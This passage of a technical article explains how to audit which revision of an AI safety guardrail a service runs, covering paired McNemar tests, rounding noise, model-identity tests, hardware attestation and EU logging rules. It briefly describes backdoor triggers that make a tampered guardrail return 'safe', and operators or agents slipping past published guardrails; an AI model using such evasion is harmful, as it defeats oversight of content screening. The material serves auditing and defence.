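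Li and colleagues also released 4,090 raw scores, which matches two models tested on 2,045 messages each. These are more useful to an auditor than the averages in the paper because, if Google updates ShieldGemma's files, anyone can run the new revision on the same messages and see which scores changed.

### What evaluations record

To repeat an evaluation, a reader needs at least the commit hash, the template, the precision (the number format the model calculates in) and the threshold. Two evaluations from August and September 2026 give only some of these in their descriptions of the experiments:

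| Detail | Wu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | Not given, but the paper links to each model | Not given |
| Template | Not given for the safety models | "Official" templates, with no version |
| Precision | Not given | Not given, but the memory figures suggest 16 bits |
| Threshold | Not given | Set on separate data for their own system; not needed for the main scores |
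| Other details | No random sampling; output limit; type of processor | Code and raw scores released |

Two papers are too few to show how common these gaps are, and the code from Li and colleagues may fill some of them. Calling a template "official" also doesn't identify which version was used, because publishers edit official templates, as Meta did with Llama Guard 2's.

Even the size of the model can be unclear. In its results tables, *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) calls one baseline "Llama Guard 3", a name shared by versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The paper puts its implementation details in an appendix, but people who copy a number from a table often copy only the label beside it.

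*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The paper states the precision, batch sizes and processors, and reports in one sentence that every dataset is "pinned to a fixed repository revision". Guardrail papers could improve their records by including a similar sentence about their models.

The choice of version can matter enormously. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrails on examples based on laws and company policies. (The benchmark is unrelated to PolyGuard, a safety model.) Their main table gives two numbers for each result, F1 and recall, the share of harmful content that a model catches. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

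| Model | Data protection (GDPR) | Code generation | Cybersecurity | Messaging on social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 16.1 | 28.3 | 61.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 88.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 32.7 | 13.8 | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 83.5 | 62.1 |

Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of the examples that violated the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, while Llama Guard 4 caught 3.4%. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 rose from 29.4 for the first Llama Guard to 60.5 for the fourth. So whether the family got better or worse depends on which harms a service needs to catch. None of these differences came from a silent revision, but they show that an average score reveals little about how a model handles a particular kind of harm.

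The row for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 looks suspicious. An F1 of 50.9 and a recall of 52.9 on the GDPR examples imply that only about 49% of the messages it flagged were harmful. About half the benchmark is harmful, so flagging messages at random would do as well. The same calculation gives between 48% and 51% for every other subject area in the table. Kang and colleagues note that this model has a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version, and take this as a sign that smaller models are not always worse. The model may be that weak, but a template that garbled the messages could produce the same scores, and a reader would need the exact prompt to tell which explanation is right.

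### How to run the comparison

A paired comparison runs the old and new revisions on the same prompts and compares each pair of verdicts:

1. **Freeze the prompts.** Collect harmful and harmless prompts with known labels, covering the languages and harm categories that matter to the service. Add a random sample of recent traffic. Save the whole set as a file and record its hash, so that nobody can drop awkward prompts later.
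2. **Fix everything else.** Use the same processor, software versions, precision, batch size, maximum message length and threshold for both revisions. Turn off random sampling.
3. **Run the old revision twice.** If any verdicts differ between the two runs, the test setup itself produces noise.
4. **Run the new revision.** Use its own template if the service loads the template from the repository. If the service keeps a copy of the prompt in its code, use that copy for both revisions.
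5. **Match the verdicts.** For each prompt, put the old verdict beside the new one. Count the changes in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.
6. **Read the prompts that flipped.** Sort them by harm category and language.
7. **Find the cause.** If the template and the weights both changed, run the old weights with the new template, and then the new weights with the old template.

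It helps to save the scores as well as the verdicts. If a prompt's score moves from 0.95 to 0.55, its verdict stays the same at a threshold of 0.5, but another small change could flip it.

Comparing the two revisions' average scores is a poor way to detect changed verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Khatri found that changes in the accuracy of probes understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

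### Other reasons a verdict can change

A problem with Llama Guard 2 shows why the test has to hold many things fixed, including the number format and how the prompt is built. In April 2024, MarktHart reported in *Given example code results in S1* that Meta's sample code labelled a harmless conversation as a violent crime. The same code correctly returned "safe" when run in float16. The maintainers reproduced the fault and traced it to the way the example built its prompt. Hugging Face fixed it with a commit on 19 April.

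That commit is probably the "template-format" edit in Llama Guard 2's history. If so, it changed at least one decision from "unsafe" to "safe". The thread shows that either a new template or a new number format could change this verdict, so an evaluator who changed both at once couldn't have told which was responsible. It doesn't show how many other messages the edit affected.

#### Rounding and batch size

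Number formats matter because computers round, and rounding means that the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

Servers process several messages together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor does a language model's billions of additions. *MarginGate* (2026) explains that this can change the last digits of the results, which can change the model's chosen word if the two leading candidates are nearly tied. For a safety model, those candidates may be "safe" and "unsafe". The same message could therefore get different verdicts depending on how busy the server is, even if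 no file has changed.

The effect of batch size depends heavily on numerical precision. Khatri ran three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters at different batch sizes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, changing the batch size altered the first generated word or word fragment for 2.1% of texts. In the 32-bit format, it altered none. The 2.1% figure is relevant to safety models because many give their verdict in the first word. Their rate is probably lower, though, because a safety model is usually confident about one of two words, while ordinary text often has several plausible next words.

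In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and varied only how they ran them. Changing the batch size flipped no labels in the 32-bit format. In bfloat16, it moved probabilities by as much as 56.7 percentage points, and labels changed mostly where the leading labels were nearly tied. If a service blocks messages that score above 0.9, many of its decisions could change even when the most likely label stays the same.

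Padding had a larger effect. Software adds blank tokens to shorter texts so that it can process texts of different lengths together. In some of the classifiers, which used GPT-2's design, padding on the left shifted the position number of every real word and changed about a fifth of the labels. Kasa and colleagues found no label changes in Qwen3, a newer model that encodes positions differently. Alibaba built Qwen3Guard on Qwen3, so the guardrail should be much less exposed to this problem.

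#### Serving software and compressed copies

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured how many answers flipped between right and wrong when they changed the way they ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 25,000 questions from general benchmarks:

| Change | Answers that flipped | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None: same command run again | 1.3% | None detected |
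| One processor instead of eight | 2.4% | None detected |
| Different model of processor | 2.7% | None detected |
| Different serving software | 2.8% | None detected |
| Numbers rounded to 8 bits (FP8) | 8.7% | None detected |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 12.6% | Fell by 1.7 points |

These questions often require long answers, in which one changed word can alter everything that follows. Flip rates are probably lower for a one-word verdict. Still, an auditor who finds that 2% of verdicts changed can't assume that the publisher changed the model.

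The 4-bit result matters because many people run compressed copies of safety models. *LlamaGuard 7B*, from TheBloke, offers copies of Meta's first Llama Guard at 2 to 8 bits per weight. Cloudflare's *llamaguard-7b-awq* describes a hosted version of one of these copies, in a format that typically uses 4 bits. An evaluation of Meta's original files may not apply to the compressed copies. To compare two revisions fairly, an operator who runs a 4-bit copy should compress both the same way.

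#### Random sampling

A model that samples its output at random can give different results for the same prompt without any change in rounding. In *inconsistent results*, webr3 ran each of 17 prompts 15 times through the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Twelve prompts got the same result every time. The model always labeled another four "unsafe" but varied the harm category. It labeled the remaining prompt, "breaking: earthquake hits San Francisco", "safe" ten times and "unsafe" five times.

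The script left the sampling settings at their defaults, which may explain the variation. Another user set the temperature to 0, which should remove the randomness, but reported that the results were still inconsistent. Whatever the cause, comparing a single run of each revision would be misleading. If a model has a one-in-three chance of labeling the earthquake prompt "unsafe", two runs of that same model will disagree 44% of the time.

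#### Removing the noise

The noise can disappear in a controlled setup. Kasa and colleagues got bit-identical scores whenever they repeated a run with the same settings. Repeating the command in the Kübler study still produced flips, probably because the serving software grouped the questions into different batches each time.

An evaluator can process messages one at a time or in batches that always contain the same messages. The evaluator can also use software designed to give the same result at any batch size. With such software, according to *DiFR* (2025), they can rerun a model on the same type of device and test whether the results are exactly equal.

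If the old revision gives identical verdicts in both runs, any verdict that changes under the new revision comes from the changed files. The evaluator should then repeat the comparison with the deployed service's settings, because the revision may behave differently at that precision and those batch sizes.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator tests two revisions on 2,000 harmful prompts. The old one catches 1,600 of them, a recall of 80%. The operator matches the verdicts and gets this table (the numbers are invented):

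| | New revision catches | New revision misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old revision caught** | 1,562 | 38 |
| **Old revision missed** | 14 | 386 |

The new revision misses 38 prompts that the old one caught and catches 14 that the old one missed, so 52 verdicts (2.6%) changed. The net loss of 24 prompts lowers recall by 1.2 percentage points, to 78.8%.

The operator can use McNemar's test (McNemar, 1947) to check whether the fall of 24 could be due to chance in the choice of prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the revisions disagree, because the other 1,948 give no information about which revision is better. If the two revisions had the same true recall, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the operator would expect about 26 flips each way.

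The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the difference between the two counts: 38 − 14 = 24.
2. Subtract 1, which gives 23. This "continuity correction" allows for the fact that counts come in whole numbers, while the curve used in the last step is smooth.
3. Square the result and divide by the number of flips: 23² ÷ 52 = 529 ÷ 52, or about 10.2. Dividing by 52 puts the difference on a standard scale, because the more flips there are, the larger the gap that chance alone can produce.
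4. Compare 10.2 with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which describes how large this number gets by chance. It exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.2 about 0.1% of the time.

The p-value is therefore about 0.001, meaning that if the revisions had equal recall, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one test in 700. This is good evidence that the new revision catches less of this kind of content.

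The share of harmful prompts caught fell by about 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). On a platform that receives 10,000 harmful prompts like those tested each day, the guardrail would miss roughly 50 to 190 more per day. The chatbot may still refuse some of those prompts, so the figures don't measure harm.

Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly and tests only for a decline. The chance of 38 or more heads in 52 fair tosses is about 0.0006. This version needs no approximation, so it is the better choice when few verdicts flip.

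An operator who ignored the pairing would have missed the decline, because treating 80% and 78.8% as results from two separate groups of 2,000 prompts gives a p-value of about 0.35. That calculation allows for one group having harder prompts by chance, which is impossible when both revisions get the same prompts.

The flip rate alone would not have settled the matter either, since 2.6% is no more than Kübler and colleagues saw when they changed only the serving software. Those harmless changes flipped answers about equally in both directions, whereas 73% of the flips in the example went the wrong way. Fixed cut-offs for the flip rate have the same weakness. A rule that flagged any change with more than 5% flips would have rejected the 8-bit model in their table, which had lost no measurable accuracy. It would also have passed a compressed version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which had only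 4.2% flips but a statistically significant 0.6-point drop in accuracy.

The operator also has to run the test on harmless prompts. A revision that catches less harmful content may also block fewer harmless prompts, and some services would accept that trade. Lowering the threshold might restore the old recall. If it does, the operator should compare the new revision's false positive rate at that threshold with the old revision's rate.

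### Looking at the flips

McNemar's test detects a net change in one direction. If 26 decisions had flipped in each direction, the test would have found nothing, although 52 decisions had changed. In a controlled setup with no noise, a single flip proves that the revision changed a decision. Judging whether the guardrail got better or worse on content like the test set requires statistics.

The next check is whether the flips are concentrated in particular kinds of prompts. Suppose 20 of the 38 new misses are among the test set's 100 Chinese prompts about self-harm. Recall on that group has fallen by up to 20 points, while overall recall has fallen by 1.2 points. A service with many Chinese-speaking users should probably reject the revision, even if its overall score had improved.

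Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 had a lower F1 score than the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, by four points on English prompts and 16 points on Chinese ones. An English-only test would have missed most of the difference.

An operator who tests 20 categories separately at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues offer several ways to combine the results. A pooled test adds up the flips from all categories and works best when a revision makes the model slightly worse at everything. Their "max drop" test takes the category with the largest decline and simulates how often chance alone would produce a largest decline at least that big. It works best when the damage is confined to one harm category, as it might be after someone rewrites that category's definition.

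Reading the prompts whose decisions changed is worthwhile even when there are too few for statistics. If the new revision misses five harmful prompts that the old one caught, and all five contain instructions in Base64, an encoding that makes text look random, it may have a specific fault in handling encoded text. The operator can then write 200 more prompts of that kind to test this.

Operators can shorten routine tests by concentrating on borderline prompts. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining questions still included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit compression. For a guardrail, this approach suits a quick daily check but is risky for approving a new revision. A faulty template or deliberate tampering can flip verdicts that never varied in the old model's repeated runs,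 and the shorter test omits those prompts.

### What a clean result doesn't rule out

If the operator runs 2,000 prompts and no verdicts flip, the true flip rate could still be above zero. If verdicts would flip on a fraction p of all prompts, the chance of seeing no flips in 2,000 is (1 − p)^2000. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.0015, so the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 0.15%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives about the same bound.

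On a service with a million messages a day, a flip rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 changed decisions a day. To lower the upper bound on the flip rate to 0.01%, the operator would need to test about 30,000 prompts and find no flips.

The bound also holds only for the traffic from which the operator randomly drew the test prompts. A test on a public benchmark of English questions therefore gives no bound for Spanish slang, long documents or future attacks. The publisher may also have trained or tuned the new revision on the benchmark, which would make it score higher there than on other prompts.

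Changes that affect only rare inputs are the hardest to detect. If a fault affects one message in a million, a random test of 2,000 messages has a 0.2% chance of including an affected one. Someone who tampers with a model can make detection even less likely by training it to return "safe" whenever a message contains a string of characters that only the attacker knows. The altered model could still match the original on every prompt in every public test.

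For this reason, a behavioural test can't replace a hash check. Matching hashes rule out a hidden trigger added since the operator approved the files. When the hashes differ, the operator needs the test to learn how the guardrail's decisions changed, if at all. The operator should also ask the publisher why the files changed, even if every verdict in the test stayed the same.

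## Establishing which guardrail a live service runs

Suppose a company publishes the lock record for its chatbot's guardrail, with a hash for every file of Llama Guard 3. An auditor can download the same files, confirm the hashes and test the model. None of this shows that the company's servers load those files when a customer types a message, so the auditor has to trust the company's statement that they do.

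An honest company may still be wrong about which guardrail it runs. A server that started before the last update still has the old files in memory, and a bug like the one in vLLM can load files from a commit that nobody requested. Large operators also make mistakes in how they distribute traffic across their servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and took weeks to detect. Those bugs degraded a chatbot's answers and didn't involve a guardrail, but a guardrail that runs on many servers can fail in the same way.

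Some operators also have a reason to cheat. A safety model uses computing power on every message, so skipping it for part of the traffic saves money.

### Evidence an outsider can get

An outsider may be offered several kinds of evidence about a live guardrail. This table ranks them from weakest to strongest as proof of which model is running:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
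|---|---|---|
| Statement by the operator | What the operator believes, or wants others to believe | It may be out of date or false |
| Version label in the response | Which version the software reports | The label may only repeat the name in the request, or stay the same when the files change |
| Logs | Which files the software recorded loading, over months | The operator writes the logs and can edit them |
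| Statistical test | Whether the service answers like a reference model | Two versions can give the same answers to the test messages |
| Inspection on site | Which files particular servers had on one day | Other servers, or the same ones a week later, may differ |
| Attestation by trusted hardware | Which program handled a particular response | It covers only what the hardware measured |

Whether a log or an inspection is the stronger evidence depends on how each is done. A log becomes much stronger if the operator sends a hash of it to an outside party every day, because a log edited later won't match its hash. An inspection is weak evidence if the operator chooses which server to show. The inspector should pick the servers, hash the files on them and send a test message through each one.

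Only the statistical test needs no cooperation from the operator, so journalists and academic researchers usually have to rely on it.

### Versions of hosted moderation services

Many services send messages to another company's moderation service and never download a safety model. They have no files to hash, so a version name is the most precise identifier they can record.

OpenAI's free moderation service returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model, which builds on GPT-4o, under the name omni-moderation-latest. The sample code in OpenAI's moderation guide still uses that name. In the guide, OpenAI also warns that it plans to "continuously upgrade" the underlying model, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. A service that blocks messages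 scoring above 0.8 could therefore start blocking different ones without any change to its own code.

Customers can avoid this by requesting a dated version. In May 2026, OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page listed one, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and described such snapshots as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent. OpenAI publishes no hash for it, so customers have to trust that the snapshot stays the same. Many customers probably don't use the dated version. The page *OpenAI Moderation* in Mozilla.ai's documentation shows that the any-guardrail library requests omni-moderation-latest by default.

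A fixed version also lasts only as long as the company runs it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told users of its older text-moderation models in April 2025 that it would shut them down, and did so that October. One of them, text-moderation-007, had its own version number, but nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat an evaluation of it. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. The list of upcoming shutdowns it published in mid-November 2026 included no moderation model.

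On cloud platforms, a version number may cover only part of the guardrail. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails has let customers save numbered versions of their settings since 2024. Each number fixes the customer's blocked topics and filter strengths, but an auditor should ask Amazon whether it also fixes the underlying classifiers. Requests to Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety include a dated interface version, which fixes the format of requests and replies, but the model behind the interface could still change.

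When the model version is unknown, the date of a test is the best remaining clue to which guardrail was running. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an outside audit of five commercial moderation services, acknowledges that their performance may vary over time. Its results describe the services at the time of testing.

### Perspective: the same texts, different scores

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is the best-documented case of a moderation model changing while keeping the same name. It scores how likely a comment is to seem rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

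In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues tested whether old Perspective scores still held. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences, each split into an opening (the "prompt") and a continuation. The dataset's creators had scored these texts with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon's team rescored them in February 2023. The team counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5, as the original code had done.

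| | Published scores | Same texts in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. These counts imply that the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although the paper reports 49%.

The texts and the threshold stayed the same, so the difference came from Perspective. A website that blocked comments scoring above 0.5 would have made different decisions in 2023 than in 2020 with the same code. The new decisions weren't necessarily worse, since early versions of Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and retraining may have removed many false alarms.

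The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models, adding models as they appeared. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the same outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of output rated toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

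The researchers found no announcement that explained the differences. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but warned that it couldn't announce every one. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers need to rescore everything else.

Jigsaw will shut down its Perspective API after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter their training data. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check the Perspective scores in those papers or use the API to compare a new model's output with an old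 one's.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved part of the record by releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a replacement can score the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. But the archive has no scores for other texts, and its scores were collected late in the service's life, so they don't show how Perspective would have scored the same texts in 2020. The team has asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves.

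Hartmann and colleagues see similar risks in the alternatives. They criticise OpenAI for putting its moderation model behind a single "latest" name, although the dated version partly addresses that objection. They also point out that open safety models such as Llama Guard depend on a policy prompt, and that developers version prompts "no more carefully than models were".

### Statistical tests of a model's identity

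An outsider who suspects that a service runs a different model from the advertised one can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a formal test for language models. The test starts from the hypothesis that the service and the trusted copy produce answers with the same probabilities, and rejects it if their answers differ by more than random sampling would explain.

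The main experiment used 25 prompts that asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia paragraph, with about ten answers per prompt from each source. The test then works as follows:

1. Compare two answers to the same prompt position by position and count the matching tokens (words or parts of words). This count measures their similarity.
2. Compute the average similarity among the reference's answers (A), among the service's answers (B), and between the two groups (C).
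3. Calculate A + B − 2C. If both groups come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with both groups drawn from the reference. If the real result is larger than 95% of these, reject the hypothesis.

With 250 answers from each source, the test detected changes such as compression and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much weaker at telling a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. The cause could have been anything from deliberate compression to a wrongly implemented setting.

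Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, and found several whose answers differed from the official ones. The paper warns that passing does not prove the seller runs the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Later work has dealt with two weaknesses. One is that honest providers also differ from each other, because they choose different sampling temperatures or add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. It runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each answer is to that model:

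z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The method first adjusts the temperature so that the answers' z-scores are centred on zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. It then counts the answers with z above 3, because a cheaper substitute model tends to leave more of these outliers.

*API-TAIL* looked for services that secretly answer 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, it detected them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In the short-answer trials, adapted versions of Gao's test and of a 2025 ranking-based test detected none after the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same honest settings.

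Of the 16 set-ups, the most relevant to silent revisions is one where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. *API-TAIL* never detected this substitute at a 10% rate, even with 400 requests. A revised safety model may differ even less from its predecessor than these two releases do from each other.

The other weakness is cost, since frequent checks need to be cheap. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", because the most common answers differ from model to model. In a study of 165 models, about 120 such questions gave an error rate of 10.6%, and a fuller set reduced it to 7.3%. At these rates, the method accepts wrong models as often as it rejects right ones. Bruckner left out moderation and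 guard models, which makes sense because a safety model should answer a request for a random number with just "safe".

### When the service returns only one label

Most of these tests don't transfer to a safety model that returns one label. *API-TAIL* needs passages of generated text. Gao's test relies on variation between answers to the same prompt, but a safety model without random sampling will usually return the same label for all ten requests, so the last nine add no information.

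Labels can still identify a model if the auditor chooses the inputs well. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested this on image classifiers and often needed fewer than three ordinary images to pick out the right model from a known set. But each answer was one of 1,000 labels, such as a breed of dog, whereas a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict can at best halve the list of candidates. Picking one model out of 1,081, the number of models and variants in the study's collection, would take at least 11 such verdicts, and many more in practice because safety models agree on most messages.

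The most efficient approach is to send the service prompts on which the candidates disagree. Suppose a paired test of two revisions of a safety model has found 52 prompts that get different verdicts, and an auditor sends them to the live service. If all 52 verdicts match the old revision's, the service is almost certainly not running the new one with the tested settings. It could still be running a third version that agrees with the old one on those prompts.

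A mixed result is harder to interpret because the service may run an unknown revision, use another threshold or template, or spread its traffic over servers with different versions. Sending each prompt several times helps, since verdicts that vary between attempts suggest differing servers or rounding noise.

A method by Chauvin and colleagues may suit an auditor who has no copy of the model and only wants to know whether it has changed. They look for "border inputs", short texts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost exactly tied. Even with sampling turned off, rounding noise makes the model give one word on some attempts and the other on the rest. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. Their mathematical analysis shows that as the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of a tied input to small changes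 grows without limit, while an input with one clearly most likely first word carries almost no information about them.

For a safety model, a border input would be a message that gets "safe" about half the time and "unsafe" otherwise. If nothing has changed, the chance of ten identical verdicts in a row is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 500, so seeing ten would be good evidence of a change.

The method works on ordinary language models. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public change log confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a safety model, and it fails if the service runs without the rounding noise, because no message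 would then get mixed verdicts.

Services that return a score are much easier to monitor. An operator who uses OpenAI's moderation service can send the same few hundred messages every week and save the scores. A shift larger than the usual noise shows that something has changed, even if every message stays on the same side of the threshold.

All these methods also require the auditor to see the guardrail's verdict. A chatbot's user sees only an answer or a refusal, and the refusal may come from the chatbot itself. Unless the service uses a distinctive message or error code for blocked requests, an outsider can't tell whether the guardrail or the chatbot refused. Sending hundreds of harmful prompts may also get the auditor's account suspended, so it's worth asking the operator for permission first. But an operator who knows which account belongs to the auditor can send its messages to a better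 guardrail.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Attestation replaces guesses from behaviour with a signed report from the machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't alter or see inside while a program runs there.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this technology to prove that a particular guardrail had processed a particular response. They built it for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It works like this:

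1. **Publication:** The operator publishes the source code of a program that contains the guardrail and passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The agent itself can stay secret.
2. **Measurement:** The operator loads the program into an enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called the measurement, before the agent is added.
3. **Response:** A user sends a message. The program runs the agent under the guardrail's control and produces a response.
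4. **Signed report:** The program hashes the message and response together. The hardware puts this hash and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that the operator can't reach.
5. **Signature check:** The user checks the signature against Amazon's public certificate.
6. **Comparison:** The user computes the expected measurement from the published code and compares it with the one in the report. The user also hashes the message and response to confirm that the report belongs to them.

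If everything matches, the published program produced that response. The user still has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing key. Anyone repeating the last step must also build exactly the same program from the source code, or trust someone who has.

Jin and colleagues simulated attacks that changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the report, or the response shown to the user, and the checks caught every attempt.

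The delay is acceptable for a chat. Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Each report added a tenth of a second, and the user's check took five milliseconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one that could run the agent, but the monthly difference is modest, at about $140 against $8.

The guardrail used Llama Guard 3, but the model didn't run in the enclave. The program sent each message to an outside provider through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The measurement therefore proved that the program requested Llama Guard 3, but not which weights the provider ran. Every report would still have passed if the provider had silently replaced the model files.

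To close the gap, the safety model has to run inside the protected area. The measured program can contain the expected SHA-256 hashes and exit at start-up if the model's files don't match, much like the start-up check for a lock record. An auditor could then trace a signed response back to a published file hash. The main obstacle is that everything in a Nitro enclave has to fit in memory. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 needs about 16 gigabytes, while the first Prompt Guard needs about 1.1. Some of NVIDIA's newer data-centre processors also support attestation, which makes larger models practical.

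Even a complete chain leaves several things unproved:

- **Threshold:** The report covers a threshold written into the measured program. It doesn't cover one that the program reads from an unmeasured settings file, and an operator could raise that threshold until almost nothing gets blocked.
- **Routing:** A valid report covers one response. The operator could send other users' messages to a copy of the agent without a guardrail, and those responses would simply have no report.
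- **Action:** The measured code determines what happens to a response inside the enclave. It can't show what other software does afterwards, such as whether a website displays a warning or restores a blocked message from another source.
- **Quality:** Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples in the experiment, and only 59% of the examples it flagged were really unsafe. A dishonest operator can also study the published guardrail and design an agent that gets past it.

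Jin and colleagues say plainly that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

### What the law requires operators to record

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on such records, but most of them don't apply yet. The rules cover high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

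The rules for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay covers most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which deals with documentation and logs, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

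As adopted in 2024, the Act contains three sets of duties that matter here:

| Subject | What the Act requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | The provider describes the system, including relevant software versions, any pre-trained or third-party tools, and changes over its lifetime, and keeps the documents for ten years |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system can record events automatically. The provider and the organisation using it each keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
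| Changes (Articles 3 and 43) | A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of whether the system complies. This means a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose |

A guardrail is covered if it is part of a high-risk system. If an employer uses a chatbot to assess job applicants, the documentation has to describe the whole system, including any Llama Guard component that screens the applicants' messages. The same component in front of a general-purpose chatbot would normally fall outside these duties, because screening messages isn't itself a high-risk use.

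Even where the duties apply, a provider might record only "Llama Guard 3", because the Act requires versions but not file hashes. It also doesn't require every log entry to identify the safety model that made the decision. Whether a silent revision counts as a substantial modification depends on its effects. Correcting a typo in a README wouldn't count, but an unplanned template change might if it made the guardrail miss so many more harmful messages that the system no longer met the Act's standards for accuracy or robustness. The provider can only find out whether the system still meets those standards by testing the change.

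China already regulates the screening of messages itself, whatever the chatbot is for. Its 2023 provisions on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images and sound, require providers to review both users' inputs and the generated results. Providers must also maintain a library of features for recognising illegal and harmful content, and keep the related network logs. But the provisions don't require a record of the exact model files either.

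### A record of one blocked request

An operator can record far more than the law requires with little overhead, because most of the entries are the same for every message and can refer to a stored lock record. This example describes a blocked question about making a bomb. The entries are invented, and angle brackets mark values that the software would fill in.

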